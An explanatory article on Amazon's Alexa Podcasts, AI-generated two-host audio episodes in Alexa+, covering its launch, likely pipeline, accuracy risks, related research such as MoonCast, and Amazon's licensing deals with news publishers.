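# Alexa Podcasts: Amazon's AI-generated audio episodes on demand

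## What Amazon launched in May 2026

Alexa Podcasts is a feature of Alexa+, the generative AI version of Amazon's voice assistant Alexa. The user names a topic and minutes later gets an audio episode about it, presented by computer-generated voices. Amazon released the feature to Alexa+ customers in the United States on 18 May 2026. Alexa+ gathers the material itself, some of it from news publishers that have agreements with Amazon, so users do not have to supply documents.

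PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, compares Alexa episodes with conventional podcasts. For a conventional podcast, human hosts record an episode, producers edit it, and an RSS feed distributes it to Spotify, Apple Podcasts, Amazon Music and other apps. The feed is a public file that lists a show's episodes and where the audio is stored. Any app can read it, so every subscriber hears the same episode and can discuss it with the others. An Alexa episode has no feed and appears in no podcast directory, because Alexa+ makes it for the one person who asked. Amazon keeps these episodes for later listening but has not stated for how long, so PPC Land's description of them as temporary is not quite right.

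Some people dislike the name for this or a similar reason. Reece (2026), in *Alexa+ can now generate audio conversations about any topic*, argued on launch day that Amazon should not call these recordings podcasts, because much of a real podcast's strength comes from the connection listeners feel with the hosts. He still thought the product was useful as an entertaining report.

Products of this kind combine a large language model (LLM), retrieval and speech synthesis. An LLM is an AI model trained on large amounts of text to generate text, and here it plans and writes the script. Its training ends at some date, so it cannot supply last night's score from memory. The system therefore retrieves documents relevant to the request and passes them to the model along with it. Tying what the model writes to those documents is called grounding. Speech synthesis then turns the finished script into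 spoken audio. The model may still hallucinate, which means presenting as fact a statement that is false or has no support in its sources, and the synthesized voice reads such a statement as fluently as the rest of the episode.

### From Alexa to Alexa+

Alexa was about ten years old when Amazon rebuilt it around LLMs. The company had previewed a generative version in September 2023, with a mode for open-ended conversation called "Let's Chat", but GeekWire reports that it never released that version to the public. Amazon instead unveiled Alexa+ at an event in New York on 26 February 2025. Goldman (2025), in *Amazon’s new AI-powered Alexa is finally here*, reported for Fortune that the assistant ran on a mix of models, including Amazon's Nova models and models from Anthropic, in which Amazon had invested $8 billion. She also cited a Washington Post report that inaccurate answers to test questions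 had delayed the public release. Accuracy was therefore a known difficulty well before Amazon used the assistant to generate episodes, although the failures of that early version are weak evidence about the current one.

Amazon released Alexa+ gradually. A limited number of customers got access from March 2025, and Amazon planned to start with households that owned certain models of the Echo Show, its smart speaker with a screen. According to PPC Land's timeline, Amazon opened Alexa+ to everyone in the United States on 4 February 2026. Members of Prime, Amazon's subscription for deliveries and entertainment, pay nothing extra for it. Others pay $19.99 a month. Non-members can also use a free tier that has only the chat function, on the web and in the Alexa app (Amazon, 2026). Amazon announced the podcast feature for "Alexa+ customers in the U.S.", so it is unclear whether someone on the free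 tier can use it.

### The forerunner at Google

Google offered AI-generated podcasts before Amazon did. In 2024, its NotebookLM tool, which answers questions about documents its user supplies, gained a feature called Audio Overview that turns those documents into a conversation between two synthetic hosts. The documents can be PDFs, Google Docs or web pages, according to Neowin's *Amazon Alexa+ can now generate podcasts in minutes using AI*. Google has since added the feature to its Gemini assistant. Eleven days before Amazon's launch, Spotify introduced a tool that lets AI agents generate audio and save it to a user's library as a private podcast.

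Alexa Podcasts differs from NotebookLM's Audio Overview in that the software, not the user, picks the sources. TechPP (2026) says in a how-to guide that this is why ordinary people will find Amazon's version useful, since they only need to describe what they want to hear. Android Authority's *Alexa takes a swing at NotebookLM and Gemini with AI podcasts* (2026) notes the convenience but cautions that it "asks you to put more faith in Amazon's AI and its source selection".

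A student who gives NotebookLM a lecture handout can check the audio against it, but someone who asks Alexa+ about Machu Picchu has nothing to check the episode against. Both products can misstate a source. Alexa+ also chooses the sources without the listener's input, so it can pick a bad one or miss an important one. A test of Audio Overview can therefore show how faithfully such a system retells the sources it was given, but not how well Amazon's system chooses them.

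### The announcement of 18 May

According to Amazon, the user tells Alexa what the episode should be about, and Alexa+ collects relevant information and presents an overview of what it plans to cover. The user can change the episode's length and direction by talking to the assistant before any audio is made. When the user is happy with the plan, Alexa+ records the episode with what Amazon calls "AI-generated host voices". The user then gets a notification on their Echo Show and in the Alexa app, and can tap it to start playback. The episode can be found later in the app's Music and More section.

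The plan is the only point in this sequence where a person checks anything. Android Authority liked it because a listener won't get several minutes into an episode before finding that Alexa misunderstood the request, and PPC Land made much the same point. The plan can reveal a misunderstanding, but it lists only topics, and most factual errors appear in full sentences. A user who asked for the Apollo missions would notice a plan about the Greek god, but the plan wouldn't help them catch a wrong launch date that first appears in the script.

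For uses, Amazon suggested five kinds of episode:

- news and entertainment, such as the highlights of last night's game, the month's new music or the reception of a new film;
- family learning, with the Apollo missions and shooting stars as examples;
- travel preparation, on Rome's ancient history, Tokyo's cultural traditions, Chicago's architecture or Machu Picchu;
- hobbies, from homebrewing and drone photography to sourdough and pickleball strategy;
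- work, such as leadership strategies or a field the listener is about to move into.

These topics make different demands on the system. An episode about last night's game depends almost entirely on retrieval, because the result is too recent to be in any model's training data. Rome's history is stable and much written about, so an LLM could produce a passable script with little retrieved material, and a listener would find it hard to tell whether it had used any. Career advice has no single right answer to check against. Amazon promises accuracy for all of these topics and repeatedly calls the episodes "audio lessons", which encourages listeners to treat them as instruction. It published three sample clips, on an upcoming sporting event, new music and Rome. The clips show what the format sounds like, but Amazon chose them, so they are no guide to the average episode.

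Amazon named the Associated Press, Reuters, the Washington Post, TIME, Forbes, Business Insider, Politico and USA Today as sources, along with publications from Condé Nast, Hearst and Vox and "more than 200 local newspapers from across the U.S." In the summary at the top of the same announcement, Amazon instead described episodes as drawing on "more than 200 news publications and a wide range of sources". Both descriptions can be true, but if the first is exact, there are more than 200 local papers in addition to the national titles. Amazon's running list of Alexa+ features supports that reading, since it includes the same national outlets and then "more than 200 additional outlets".

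Some press coverage added to the confusion. The Next Web's *Amazon’s new Alexa feature generates entire podcast episodes using AI* (2026) lists agreements with more than 200 news organisations, including the Associated Press and Reuters, "along with" more than 200 local newspapers, so a reader could fairly add the two figures and get four hundred.

Amazon presented these outlets as partners of Alexa+ as a whole, whose work lets the assistant deliver current news. It did not promise that any given episode would use them. Amazon has not named the "wide range of sources" beyond the news publications, and an episode on sourdough or shooting stars may well draw mainly on those. TheWrap's headline, *Amazon’s Alexa Will Now Create AI Podcasts From News Articles on Demand*, therefore overstates the role of news articles. Amazon has not disclosed how much of the material comes from them, and the share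 presumably varies a great deal with the topic.

### Details that came from the press

Reports in the following days agree with Amazon's announcement on the main steps but add details it lacks, most often that users can set the tone. The Next Web says users can set length, tone and focus. So does eWEEK's *Alexa+ Can Now Turn Any Topic Into an AI Podcast*, which credits the information to the technology news site TechCrunch. Hill, writing for the audio trade site RAIN News, mentions tone and length. TechPP gives sample requests to make the podcast five minutes shorter, focus more on the history than on current times, and make the tone more casual and warmer.

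Amazon mentions only length and direction as things users can change, but the omission of tone may matter little in practice. Users request changes in ordinary conversation, so they can ask for a warmer tone, and an LLM that writes scripts could probably produce one. It is unclear whether Amazon built in a tone setting, and none of these reports describes an episode before and after a user asked for a different tone.

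Alexa+ has four personality styles: Brief, Chill, Sweet and Sassy. Amazon (2025) describes them on its main page about the assistant as ways to shape how Alexa responds to the user. The page does not connect them with the synthetic hosts, so a listener's chosen style may not affect how podcast episodes sound.

The number of hosts also comes from the press, as Amazon referred only to host voices in the plural. The Next Web described two co-hosts talking back and forth, and ProPakistani's *Amazon Alexa+ Can Now Create AI Podcasts On Demand* cites The Verge for a pair of AI hosts. There is little reason to doubt the number, since it fits Amazon's plural and anyone could have heard both hosts in the sample clips.

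Reports are less clear about which devices support the feature. TechPP says that older Echo speakers cannot use it, but later says that users can start an episode from a standard Echo speaker. PPC Land noted that Amazon had not specified whether speakers without a screen work the same way. Amazon's feature list has since used broader wording than the announcement, referring to delivery to "your Echo device or Alexa app" rather than specifically to an Echo Show. This suggests, but does not confirm, that a screen is unnecessary.

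### What Amazon did not disclose

According to PPC Land, Amazon did not identify the LLM that assembles the content or the speech synthesis model, or say whether it made the voices itself. Amazon writes that Alexa+ in general uses LLMs available through Bedrock, its cloud service for AI models, and these include Nova and Anthropic models, according to reports from the 2025 unveiling. It is reasonable to guess that the podcast feature uses some of the same models, but this has not been confirmed. Hallucination rates differ enough between models that testing one does not show how often another hallucinates.

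Amazon says an episode takes "minutes" to generate. As PPC Land noted, that could mean two or fifteen, so someone about to leave for work can't tell whether the episode will be ready in time. Amazon also gave no minimum or maximum episode length, although length is one of the two things it invites users to change.

More importantly, Amazon did not say whether listeners can find out which sources an episode used. The Next Web wrote that an episode gives the user no link to click and that the journalism behind it is invisible to the listener. This may be correct, but the article does not describe anyone using the feature. The synthetic hosts might name a newspaper aloud, or the app might list sources beside the episode. If neither happens, a listener who doubts a claim has to search for its source without any leads.

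Amazon used the word "accurate" twice in the announcement, both times in connection with its news partners, but published no error rate or other measurement to support it. It did not describe any check on the script before the voices read it, or any way to report a mistake. It also did not explain what happens to a saved episode when a newspaper corrects the article behind it. A conventional podcaster can replace the audio file or put a note in the feed, so listeners who look can find the correction. Amazon may have some equivalent, but it has not described one.

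Amazon's help pages do not fill these gaps, and none appears to be about generated episodes. *Discover Podcasts and Get Recommendations with Alexa+* explains how to find and play existing shows. Its sample commands include asking Alexa to *play* a podcast about a topic, whereas TechPP's examples for a generated episode begin with *make*, *generate* or *create*. A user who picks the wrong verb might therefore get a show with human hosts instead of a generated one, or the reverse.

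### Changes up to December 2026

In July, Amazon listed podcast episodes on any topic among the abilities of Alexa+. The feature was still on Amazon's running feature list in late November, about six months after launch, described as "a fully produced audio episode in minutes". Both descriptions refer to podcast episodes without using the name Alexa Podcasts, but Amazon does not appear to have formally renamed the feature or the assistant. When Amazon (2026) presented new devices on 28 October, it wrote of "the latest Alexa" and "the new Alexa", but it also continued to use the name Alexa+.

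Amazon has not published a cap on the number of episodes a user can make. Android Authority's *Amazon users now have three ways to access Alexa Plus* described access as unlimited for Prime members and paying customers, but it was published in February, three months before the podcast feature existed, so its description can't be taken to cover episodes.

At launch, Amazon said it was "thinking about" adding personalised news briefings and audio based on a user's own documents. Two outlets described the plans more strongly. The Next Web wrote that Amazon was "developing" the capability and PPC Land that it was "working on" it, though PPC Land added that Amazon had given no timeline and made no firm commitment.

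Amazon now offers briefings. According to its help page *What Is Briefing with Alexa+?*, Alexa+ generates these short news summaries from licensed local, national and international articles and updates them through the day. *How to Personalize Your Daily Briefing with Alexa+* explains that users can ask for the briefing at any time and choose topics, cities and regions in the app. The help pages are undated, so this may or may not be the product Amazon had in mind in May. Either way, it is a separate feature from Alexa Podcasts, since the user does not approve a plan and Amazon does not mention hosts.

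The briefing page includes the word "licensed", but in the May podcast announcement Amazon wrote only that it had "partnered" with publishers. A content licence is a contract that lets a company use a publisher's work in stated ways, usually for payment. Permission to summarise an article in a briefing does not necessarily cover a long conversation between synthetic hosts.

NotebookLM can make audio episodes from a user's documents, but Amazon has not said that Alexa+ can. Alexa+ customers can already upload or email files, and Amazon suggests that they ask for a quiz on their study materials or a conversation about their homeowners' association rules, but it does not suggest an audio episode.

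Alexa+ has spread beyond the United States. Amazon (2025) reported in a June 2026 update to its Canadian announcement that everyone in Canada could now use the assistant, in English and French. By the end of October it had also reached Mexico, Brazil, India, Australia, the United Kingdom and five other European countries. Alexa+ launched in Japan on 29 October. Early access there is free for eligible customers, and the service will later cost ¥3,000 a month for those without Prime. Amazon (2026) plans to add more than ten countries in 2027. However, the United States is the only country where Amazon has confirmed that Alexa Podcasts is available. Amazon warns on its main page that features vary by region, and the partners it named for the podcast launch are largely American, including the local newspapers.

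## How a request becomes a two-voice episode

Amazon has not published the design of Alexa Podcasts. It confirms only the steps in its launch announcement, from gathering information to notifying the user. The rest has to be inferred from the company's general statements about Alexa+ and from published systems that do a similar job. Some inferences are hard to avoid, such as that a model supplies the words the two voices speak.

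Suppose a user preparing for a trip asks for an episode on the history of Rome. The request would probably go through the stages below, each listed with a made-up example of what could go wrong.

| Stage | Input | Output | Possible error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interpreting the request | The user's spoken words | A task with a topic, purpose and length | Alexa+ plays an existing show about Rome |
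| Retrieval | The topic and purpose | Documents about Rome | A careless travel blog gets in and a good history does not |
| Episode plan | The documents and the user's wishes | A list of topics that the user can change | The plan jumps from Romulus to Augustus and skips the Republic |
| Script | The approved plan and the documents | The full text | Vespasian opens the Colosseum, when in fact his son Titus did |
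| Dividing the script | The full text | Lines labelled for each host | A host answers her own question |
| Speech synthesis | The labelled lines | Audio | The wrong voice reads a line |
| Delivery | The audio | A notification and a saved episode | A museum in the episode has closed by the time of the trip |

Real systems may merge some of these stages. An LLM can write the script as a dialogue from the start, and some speech models produce the words and the voice together.

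### Interpreting the request

Amazon calls the parts of Alexa+ that carry out tasks "experts." Each combines systems, instructions and APIs (interfaces that let one program call another) to handle one type of task, such as controlling lights or ordering food. Amazon lists podcast episodes among the things Alexa+ can create with experts, so the Rome request presumably goes to one that makes podcasts.

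Luu Tran, an engineer who worked on Alexa+, explained in a conference talk how an LLM handles a request. Kazuya's *AWS re:Invent 2025* contains a machine-made transcript of the talk. The LLM first chooses an expert, then one of that expert's APIs, and then fills in the details the API needs. For a reminder, these include the time and the message. For an episode, they would probably include the topic, the length and anything the user said about the trip.

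Tran thought the first choice was probably the hardest and the most important, because the system can hardly recover from a wrong one. He also warned that errors compound. If a model made four such choices, each with an independent 98% chance of being right, it would get all four right only about 92% of the time.

Alexa+ has to carry out ordinary commands quickly, since people expect the lights to come on almost at once. Tran said that his team's models took orders of magnitude longer to write text than to read the same amount, so the team did not let them reason in writing before they acted, although this can improve accuracy. Episodes are much less urgent. Ten minutes of speech is about 1,500 words, which a current LLM can write in well under a minute, so a wait of several minutes would leave time for reasoning or for checking the script. It is not known whether Amazon uses the time that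 way.

### The models behind Alexa+

In February 2025 Amazon described a routing system that matches each request with the model best suited to it, which may be one of Amazon's Nova models, Anthropic's Claude or another model on Bedrock. Some requests don't need an LLM. Tran gave "Alexa, stop" as an example, and said that Alexa+ also uses many smaller models trained for single purposes.

For some requests, the system starts a fast, less accurate model and a slower, more accurate one at the same time. It begins work on the fast model's answer and discards that work if the slower model gives a different answer. This saves time on a command but would be of little use for a script that the user expects to wait for.

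Amazon has not published how Alexa+ chooses a model. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, does document the router it offers Bedrock customers. For each prompt, that router predicts how good each model's response would be, and it switches from a default model only if the predicted improvement exceeds a threshold the customer sets. Alexa+ may use something similar, but AWS doesn't say so.

Accounts have conflicted from the start about how much work each model does. In February 2025, CNBC's sources said that Claude was handling most questions to the new Alexa. Amazon called this false and said Nova had handled over 70% of conversations in the previous four weeks, including complex requests, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Denies Anthropic AI Is Powering Advanced Alexa Capabilities*. A year later, the head of Alexa, Daniel Rausch, told CNBC that most traffic ran on Nova and that Amazon used "upwards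 of 70 different models". eWeek's *Amazon Explores $50B OpenAI Deal to Power Alexa* cites both his remarks and reports that Claude handled many of the more complex queries. In June 2026, The Next Web's *Amazon seeks cheaper AI alternatives as Anthropic shifts to token-based pricing* still described Alexa as relying heavily on Claude.

Rausch's statement and the later reports could all be true. Many Alexa requests are presumably for timers, music and lights, so Nova could handle most requests even if Claude writes most of the long texts. A model's share of all requests is therefore weak evidence of whether it writes the podcast scripts.

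The mix of models has also been changing, partly because of cost. Internal documents from late 2025 and early 2026, obtained by Business Insider, show Amazon moving Alexa+ requests from Claude to its own models, according to TechNews' *亞馬遜重整 Alexa+ 架構，逐漸用自家模型取代 Anthropic Claude 以壓低 AI 支出* (2026). Amazon was also storing responses for reuse and making some of them less varied, to avoid needless computation. In February 2026, Amazon and OpenAI agreed to develop customised models for Amazon's customer-facing applications.

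Ten weeks after the podcast launch, Amazon began to retire most of its main Nova models in favour of a single new one (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models*). At its re:Invent conference in December, Amazon presented Ergo, a model with 1.1 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers set during training). Herrera (2026), in *Why Amazon isn’t done with AI models yet*, describes Ergo as built for software engineering and for agents, and does not connect it with Alexa. The model that writes episodes today may therefore well differ from the one used in May, so a test from launch week could already be out of date.

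### Retrieval and the plan

Tran confirmed that Alexa+ uses retrieval to find information missing from a model's training data. For a traveller to Rome, this is mainly recent changes, such as an excavation that opened last spring.

Retrieval systems usually turn a request into one or more searches, rank the passages they find and put the top-ranked ones into the model's prompt. The ranking depends heavily on how closely a passage matches the search, and a close match may still be wrong. The results also depend on which archives are searched. Amazon's named partners are news publishers, whose archives probably hold more travel features and reports of new finds than accounts of the Roman Republic. If Alexa+ relied mainly on them, a newly discovered mosaic might get more airtime than the wars with Carthage, though this is only a guess.

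Retrieving more documents does not always help. When Tran's team found mistakes, it added examples of correct behaviour to the prompt, and after a while accuracy fell. Irrelevant material also did harm. A list of the lights in the house helped with a request to turn one on but made a request for music more likely to fail. Tran's experience was with commands, and he said that models had since improved. Still, a model given twenty overlapping articles about Rome could plausibly miss the two that matter.

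The episode plan lets the user make changes, and it may also improve the script. The evidence comes from *MoonCast*, in which Ju, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe a podcast generator developed by researchers at Moonshot AI, the University of Science and Technology of China and other institutions. When they asked an LLM to write a script directly from a source, the result was often vague and left out important information. They therefore had it first write a briefing document with an abstract, the main topics, key citations, a conclusion and explanations of difficult terms, and then write the script from that document. Amazon's plan may be the visible part of a similar outline.

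Alexa+ gathers its information before it presents the plan. If the user then asks for less about emperors and more about what ordinary Romans ate, the documents already retrieved may contain almost nothing on food. Amazon has not said whether the system would search again or the LLM would fill the gap from its training data.

### Why a grounded script can still be wrong

Grounding reduces invention because the model can take a date from a relevant passage in the prompt instead of reconstructing it from patterns in its training. But the model still writes by predicting likely text, and while the prompt makes some continuations more likely than others, nothing forces each sentence to match a passage. In 2025, Amazon acknowledged that LLMs sometimes hallucinate and said it had built systems to "help" Alexa+ use grounding techniques, but it didn't claim to have solved the problem.

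A model can misread a source that is correct. If an article explains that Vespasian began the Colosseum and Titus opened it in AD 80, a script that shortens this may say that Vespasian opened it. A check that only looked for the script's names and dates in the article would miss the error, because they all appear there.

Merging two sources can create a claim that neither contains. Legend puts the founding of Rome in 753 BC, while archaeologists have found signs of settlement on the site from centuries earlier. A model given one article on the legend and one on the archaeology might write that archaeologists date the founding to 753 BC. This error is harder to catch than a wrong date, because a listener who looks up 753 BC will find it widely given as the year Rome was founded.

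Attribution is also easily lost. The Roman historian Tacitus reports a rumour that Nero sang while the city burned. Shortening this to "Nero sang while Rome burned" makes it livelier but presents the rumour as fact. Radio writers are also tempted to cut qualifications, which are tedious to listen to, but a human writer who cuts one at least has the chance to notice.

Turning the material into a conversation adds another difficulty, because articles about Rome rarely consist of questions and answers. The model has to invent the questions, along with the reactions, jokes and comparisons that make the exchange sound natural. Much of this is harmless, such as a host saying "wow", but a question can carry a false assumption. If one host asks what Julius Caesar was like as emperor and the other describes his character accurately, the listener is still left with the false impression that Caesar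 was an emperor. Agreement can also mislead. One host might say that nobody today could make concrete as good as the Romans', and if the other replies "exactly", the exaggeration sounds like something they both know.

A second model could check the script against the documents before the voices read it. Banter makes this harder because the checker must first identify which remarks are claims. Requiring a source for every line would remove the banter, but a checker that skipped casual remarks would miss the one about concrete.

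Tran described a related tension in Alexa+'s ordinary replies between just giving an answer and embellishing it a little, such as by teasing the Yankees when the user supports the Boston Red Sox. Amazon hasn't said how much the podcast hosts can embellish.

### Amazon's live podcast generator

In April 2026, about six weeks before Alexa Podcasts launched, Madhavi Evana and three colleagues at Amazon Web Services (AWS) published a tutorial on building a two-host podcast generator with Amazon Nova 2 Sonic, a model that takes in speech and produces speech. AWS had introduced the model in *Announcing Amazon Nova 2 Sonic for real-time conversational AI* (2025). The college HKU SPACE reposted the tutorial in full as *Building real-time conversational podcasts with Amazon Nova 2 Sonic* (2026).

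The user types a topic into a web page. A host with the voice "Matthew" introduces it and asks follow-up questions, and an expert with the voice "Tiffany" answers. For each turn, the program opens a new connection to the model and sends a prompt based on the speaker's role and the conversation so far. The new connection keeps anything left over from one turn out of the next, and the conversation history lets each speaker refer back to what the other said. Episodes typically last two to five minutes. AWS's *Getting started with speech-to-speech* mentions an eight-minute limit on a single connection to the model, which longer episodes should avoid because each turn has its own connection.

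Nova 2 Sonic produces a preliminary version of its output and then a final one, so a program that played both would repeat itself. The tutorial's code keeps only the final version. It also removes speech the model has marked as interrupted, text that exactly duplicates earlier text, and duplicate pieces of audio, identified by a short fingerprint computed from the data. These filters make the conversation sound clean but do not check its factual accuracy.

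The demonstration as described has no retrieval step, so "Tiffany" would answer a question about Rome from what the model learned in training. The tutorial notes, however, that developers can connect the model to a collection of documents. If Tiffany gave a wrong date in her first answer, it would enter the conversation history, and the host's next question might build on it.

Nothing public links this demonstration to Alexa Podcasts. Evana and her colleagues call it a proof of concept for education, and the designs seem to differ. The demonstration streams a conversation as it generates it, with no finished script to inspect. Alexa+ agrees a plan with the user and delivers a recording minutes later, which fits better with a system that writes the whole script first. The tutorial does show that Amazon had a speech model capable of two-host conversation before Alexa Podcasts launched.

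### Why long conversations are hard to synthesise

Reading one sentence aloud is much easier than performing a ten-minute conversation. A system could read each turn separately and join the recordings, but the result tends to sound stitched together because neither voice responds to how the other has just spoken. A voice can also drift over a long recording. Natural speech also has hesitations and half-finished thoughts that written prose lacks.

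MoonCast deals with this by generating the whole conversation as one sequence. It represents speech as numbered codes, much as an LLM represents text as tokens. At a common rate of 50 codes per second, five minutes of speech comes to 15,000 codes. The model gets the entire script and a sample of three to ten seconds from each speaker, with a transcript, and predicts the codes one after another. In other words, it learns the probability

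p(conversation audio | sample transcripts, script, sample audio).

Each new code can depend on everything either host has already said and on lines still to come in the script. A special code marks each change of speaker. A second model turns the codes into sound in three-second chunks. Each chunk can draw on the earlier ones so that the joins are smooth.

Ju and colleagues trained the model on progressively harder audio, starting with single turns by one speaker, then long audiobook recordings with two speakers, and finally podcasts and other conversations. They used roughly half a million hours of Chinese and English audio. The finished system could produce episodes of up to ten minutes.

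Five evaluators then rated episodes made from two PDFs and two web pages. The two comparison systems were CosyVoice2, an existing speech model, and a version of MoonCast trained only on single turns. Both generated each turn separately and joined the results. The average ratings for English were as follows (higher is better).

| Measure | MoonCast | CosyVoice2 | Single-turn version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
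| Spontaneity | 4.63 | 3.78 | 3.58 |
| Coherence between turns | 4.50 | 3.80 | 3.58 |
| Intelligibility | 4.63 | 4.55 | 3.93 |
| Speech quality | 4.25 | 4.33 | 3.83 |
| Similarity to the sample voice | 4.08 | 4.38 | 3.98 |

In Chinese, MoonCast led on all five measures, with 4.25 for spontaneity against 3.85 for the better of its rivals. Ju and colleagues conclude that their system consistently beats the others, including on speech quality and voice similarity, but CosyVoice2 was rated higher on those two measures in English. MoonCast also scored well below CosyVoice2 in an automatic comparison of voices in English, at 0.53 against 0.73. Generating the conversation as a whole clearly made it flow better, but in English it seems to have somewhat reduced voice similarity. With five evaluators and four sources, the smaller gaps could easily be chance.

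A second experiment tested how a script's wording affects how spontaneous the speech sounds. The researchers had an LLM remove the spontaneous details from transcripts of seven Chinese podcasts and then add similar details back. The same speech model read all three versions. The original transcripts scored 4.16 for spontaneity, the stripped ones 3.21 and the ones with details added back 4.03, while the human recordings scored 4.73. Much of what makes a synthetic host sound spontaneous therefore comes from the script.

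MoonCast prompts the LLM to include fillers such as "um" and "you know", responses such as "yeah", repetitions and informal grammar. A person who says "um" before a date may be unsure of it, but in a script like this the "um" is there only because the LLM was told to sound casual. Amazon probably uses the same technique, though this is unconfirmed. If it does, listeners can't use a host's hesitation or fluency to judge whether a claim is reliable.

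Fillers can also lead the speech model to give words to the wrong speaker, as MoonCast sometimes did. In a line about climate change "um and its impact", the "um" could be the host hesitating or the guest responding. Settings that allowed more varied speech made it more spontaneous but also made these mix-ups more frequent. In a Rome episode, the host who asked about Nero might also answer the question, which would be confusing but not change any facts.

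MoonCast first appeared in March 2025, so its ratings are weak evidence about how Amazon's voices sound in late 2026. Amazon may also have had an easier task. MoonCast imitates any voice from a few seconds of audio, whereas Alexa Podcasts needs only a few hosts, and Amazon could train on many hours of audio from each.

The recording doesn't change after Alexa+ delivers it. Someone who makes the Rome episode in May and plays it on the plane in September will hear May's information, so details such as ticket prices may be out of date, though the material on Nero should still be current.

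## What publishers are paid and what they may lose

Amazon pays news publishers for articles that Alexa+ can use, but most of the terms are secret. Digiday, a media and marketing trade site, noted in a review of 2025 that Amazon claimed over 200 outlets for Alexa+, while the Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, had recorded only 13 Amazon partners. The best-documented agreement is with the New York Times, which Amazon did not list as a partner for Alexa Podcasts.

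### The agreements

In December 2024, Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported that Amazon wanted national and local publishers as partners, would pay them under licences and would attribute news answers to them. Amazon unveiled Alexa+ the following February, and within hours Condé Nast, the publisher of Vogue and the New Yorker, announced that it was taking part. MediaPost's *Conde Nast And Other Publishers To Leverage Amazon's New Alexa+* reports that Condé Nast's statement named eleven national partners, including itself, and "more than 200 additional outlets".

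Amazon named the same eleven publishers when it launched Alexa Podcasts fifteen months later. It therefore seems to have relied on its existing partners for the new feature, though it may have privately amended their contracts.

The New York Times signed with Amazon in May 2025, too late for the original list. According to Press Gazette's *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (2026), the deal lets Amazon train its own models on articles from the Times, NYT Cooking and the sports site The Athletic. Amazon may also show summaries and short excerpts in products such as Alexa. EMARKETER's *The New York Times cashes in on AI’s hunger for premium news*, citing the Wall Street Journal, puts the price at $20 million to $25 million a year, close to 1% of the Times's revenue.

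It is unclear whether an Alexa episode can draw on a Times article. Amazon may have reused a list that predates its agreement with the Times, or the agreement may not cover podcasts. Digiday's *Amazon and The New York Times’ AI deal signals a new wave* found the newspaper's announcement vague even on whether its articles would be used for Alexa+.

Besides their Alexa+ licences, Condé Nast and Hearst each signed a multi-year contract with Amazon in July 2025 for Rufus, an assistant that answers shoppers' questions. Both publishers confirmed the Rufus contracts to Digiday, but *Condé Nast and Hearst strike Amazon AI licensing deals for Rufus* gives no payment figures. The separate contracts may mean that a licence for one Amazon product does not automatically cover another. However, Alexa Podcasts is part of Alexa+, so Amazon has a better case for applying the existing licences to it than it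 would have had with Rufus.

Reach, which publishes the Daily Mirror and many regional papers in Britain, announced an agreement with Amazon in early March 2026. Its chief executive, Piers North, told staff that Reach's content "supports" Amazon's Nova model and is a source for Alexa's answers, and that payment depends on use. Reach told investors the same, describing "a new recurring revenue stream", but has not published the rate. Alexa Podcasts launched only in the United States, so the contract is relevant here mainly as evidence of how Amazon is willing to pay publishers.

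| Publisher | Agreement became public | Announced uses | Payment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New York Times | May 2025 | Training; summaries and short excerpts | Reportedly $20–25 million a year |
| Condé Nast | February 2025 (Alexa+), July 2025 (Rufus) | Summaries in Alexa+; shopping answers | Secret |
| Hearst | February 2025 (Alexa+), July 2025 (Rufus) | News and information in Alexa+; shopping answers | Secret |
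| Reach | March 2026 | Support for Nova; Alexa's answers | Per use, at a secret rate |
| The nine other national partners | February 2025 | News and information in Alexa+ | Secret |
| More than 200 local newspapers | February 2025, as "additional outlets" | News and information in Alexa+ | Secret |

These are the dates the agreements became public, and some publishers may have signed much earlier. Digiday understood that at least one had reached an agreement with Amazon in 2024.

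How Amazon signed up the local newspapers is not public either, but it may not have negotiated with each one. In July 2025, Gannett, the owner of USA Today, licensed that paper and over 200 local publications to the AI search company Perplexity in a single agreement. USA Today is also one of Amazon's partners, and Amazon has a similar number of local papers. This suggests, but does not prove, that a similar group contract could cover most of them. Under such a contract, the money would go to the parent company, which would decide how much of it reaches a local newsroom.

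### Flat fees and payment by use

AI companies have mostly paid publishers up front, but Publishers Weekly reported in February 2026 that publishers were pressing for fees that rise with use. In *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (Davies, 2026), an executive at the magazine group People Inc. calls its agreement with Meta an "all-you-can-eat flat access deal". A publisher with such a contract receives a known sum even if nobody asks about its subjects. If Alexa Podcasts became very popular, though, the publisher would earn nothing extra until it could renegotiate. The Times's reported payment looks like a flat fee, although the $5 million range leaves room for a variable part.

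Reach's CEO, Piers North, preferred payment by use, partly because it lets Reach see more of what happens to its articles. But such a contract has to define a use, which is difficult for a podcast. Suppose Alexa+ retrieves twenty articles for an episode on Rome, the script draws on five of them, and the hosts name one newspaper. Amazon might owe for twenty uses, five or one, and it might owe more if the listener replays the episode. Tobitt (2026), in *Reach CEO Piers North says AI approach ‘mixture of courtship and courts’*, writes that Amazon pays every time Alexa or Nova uses Reach's content, which doesn't settle how to count the uses.

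In November 2026, Yahoo joined a collective licence for the use of publishers' content in AI products. According to a description quoted in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model* (Deck, 2026), allocations depend on how an AI product uses the content, for instance for grounding or for display in an answer, and on whether it credits the publisher. Under rules like these, Amazon could pay more for a podcast whose hosts name their sources than for one whose hosts don't.

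### Training, retrieval and new audio

A publisher can give an AI company three permissions. Permission to train lets the company use articles to adjust a model's parameters, which is hard to undo when the contract ends. Permission to retrieve lets it fetch an article when a user asks about a topic, so the publisher can withdraw access later. Permission to turn articles into new audio covers a script and recording that the publisher never made.

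Publishers sell these permissions separately. Le Monde's contract with Perplexity allows answers based on its articles but excludes training. The Washington Post was an Alexa+ partner in mid-2025, but EMARKETER wrote that the paper had no ties to Amazon's AI training. The Times allowed both training and the use of summaries. North's word "supports" could mean that Amazon trains Nova on Reach's articles, but he did not say so.

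None of the publicly described terms mentions podcasts. Amazon could reasonably argue that the terms already cover them, because Alexa is a voice assistant and a licence to use summaries in it presumably includes reading them aloud. On that reading, an episode is a longer spoken summary.

The Times, however, announced "summaries and short excerpts", and a ten-minute conversation that merges several articles and adds jokes does not easily fit either term. Google's arrangements also suggest that audio can be treated separately. When it announced a pilot programme with publishers in December 2025, it listed audio briefings and written article overviews as separate experiments, and promised attribution and links for both. PPC Land considered the audio question unresolved across the industry. Only the contracts could settle it for Amazon, and they may well contain an unpublished clause on audio.

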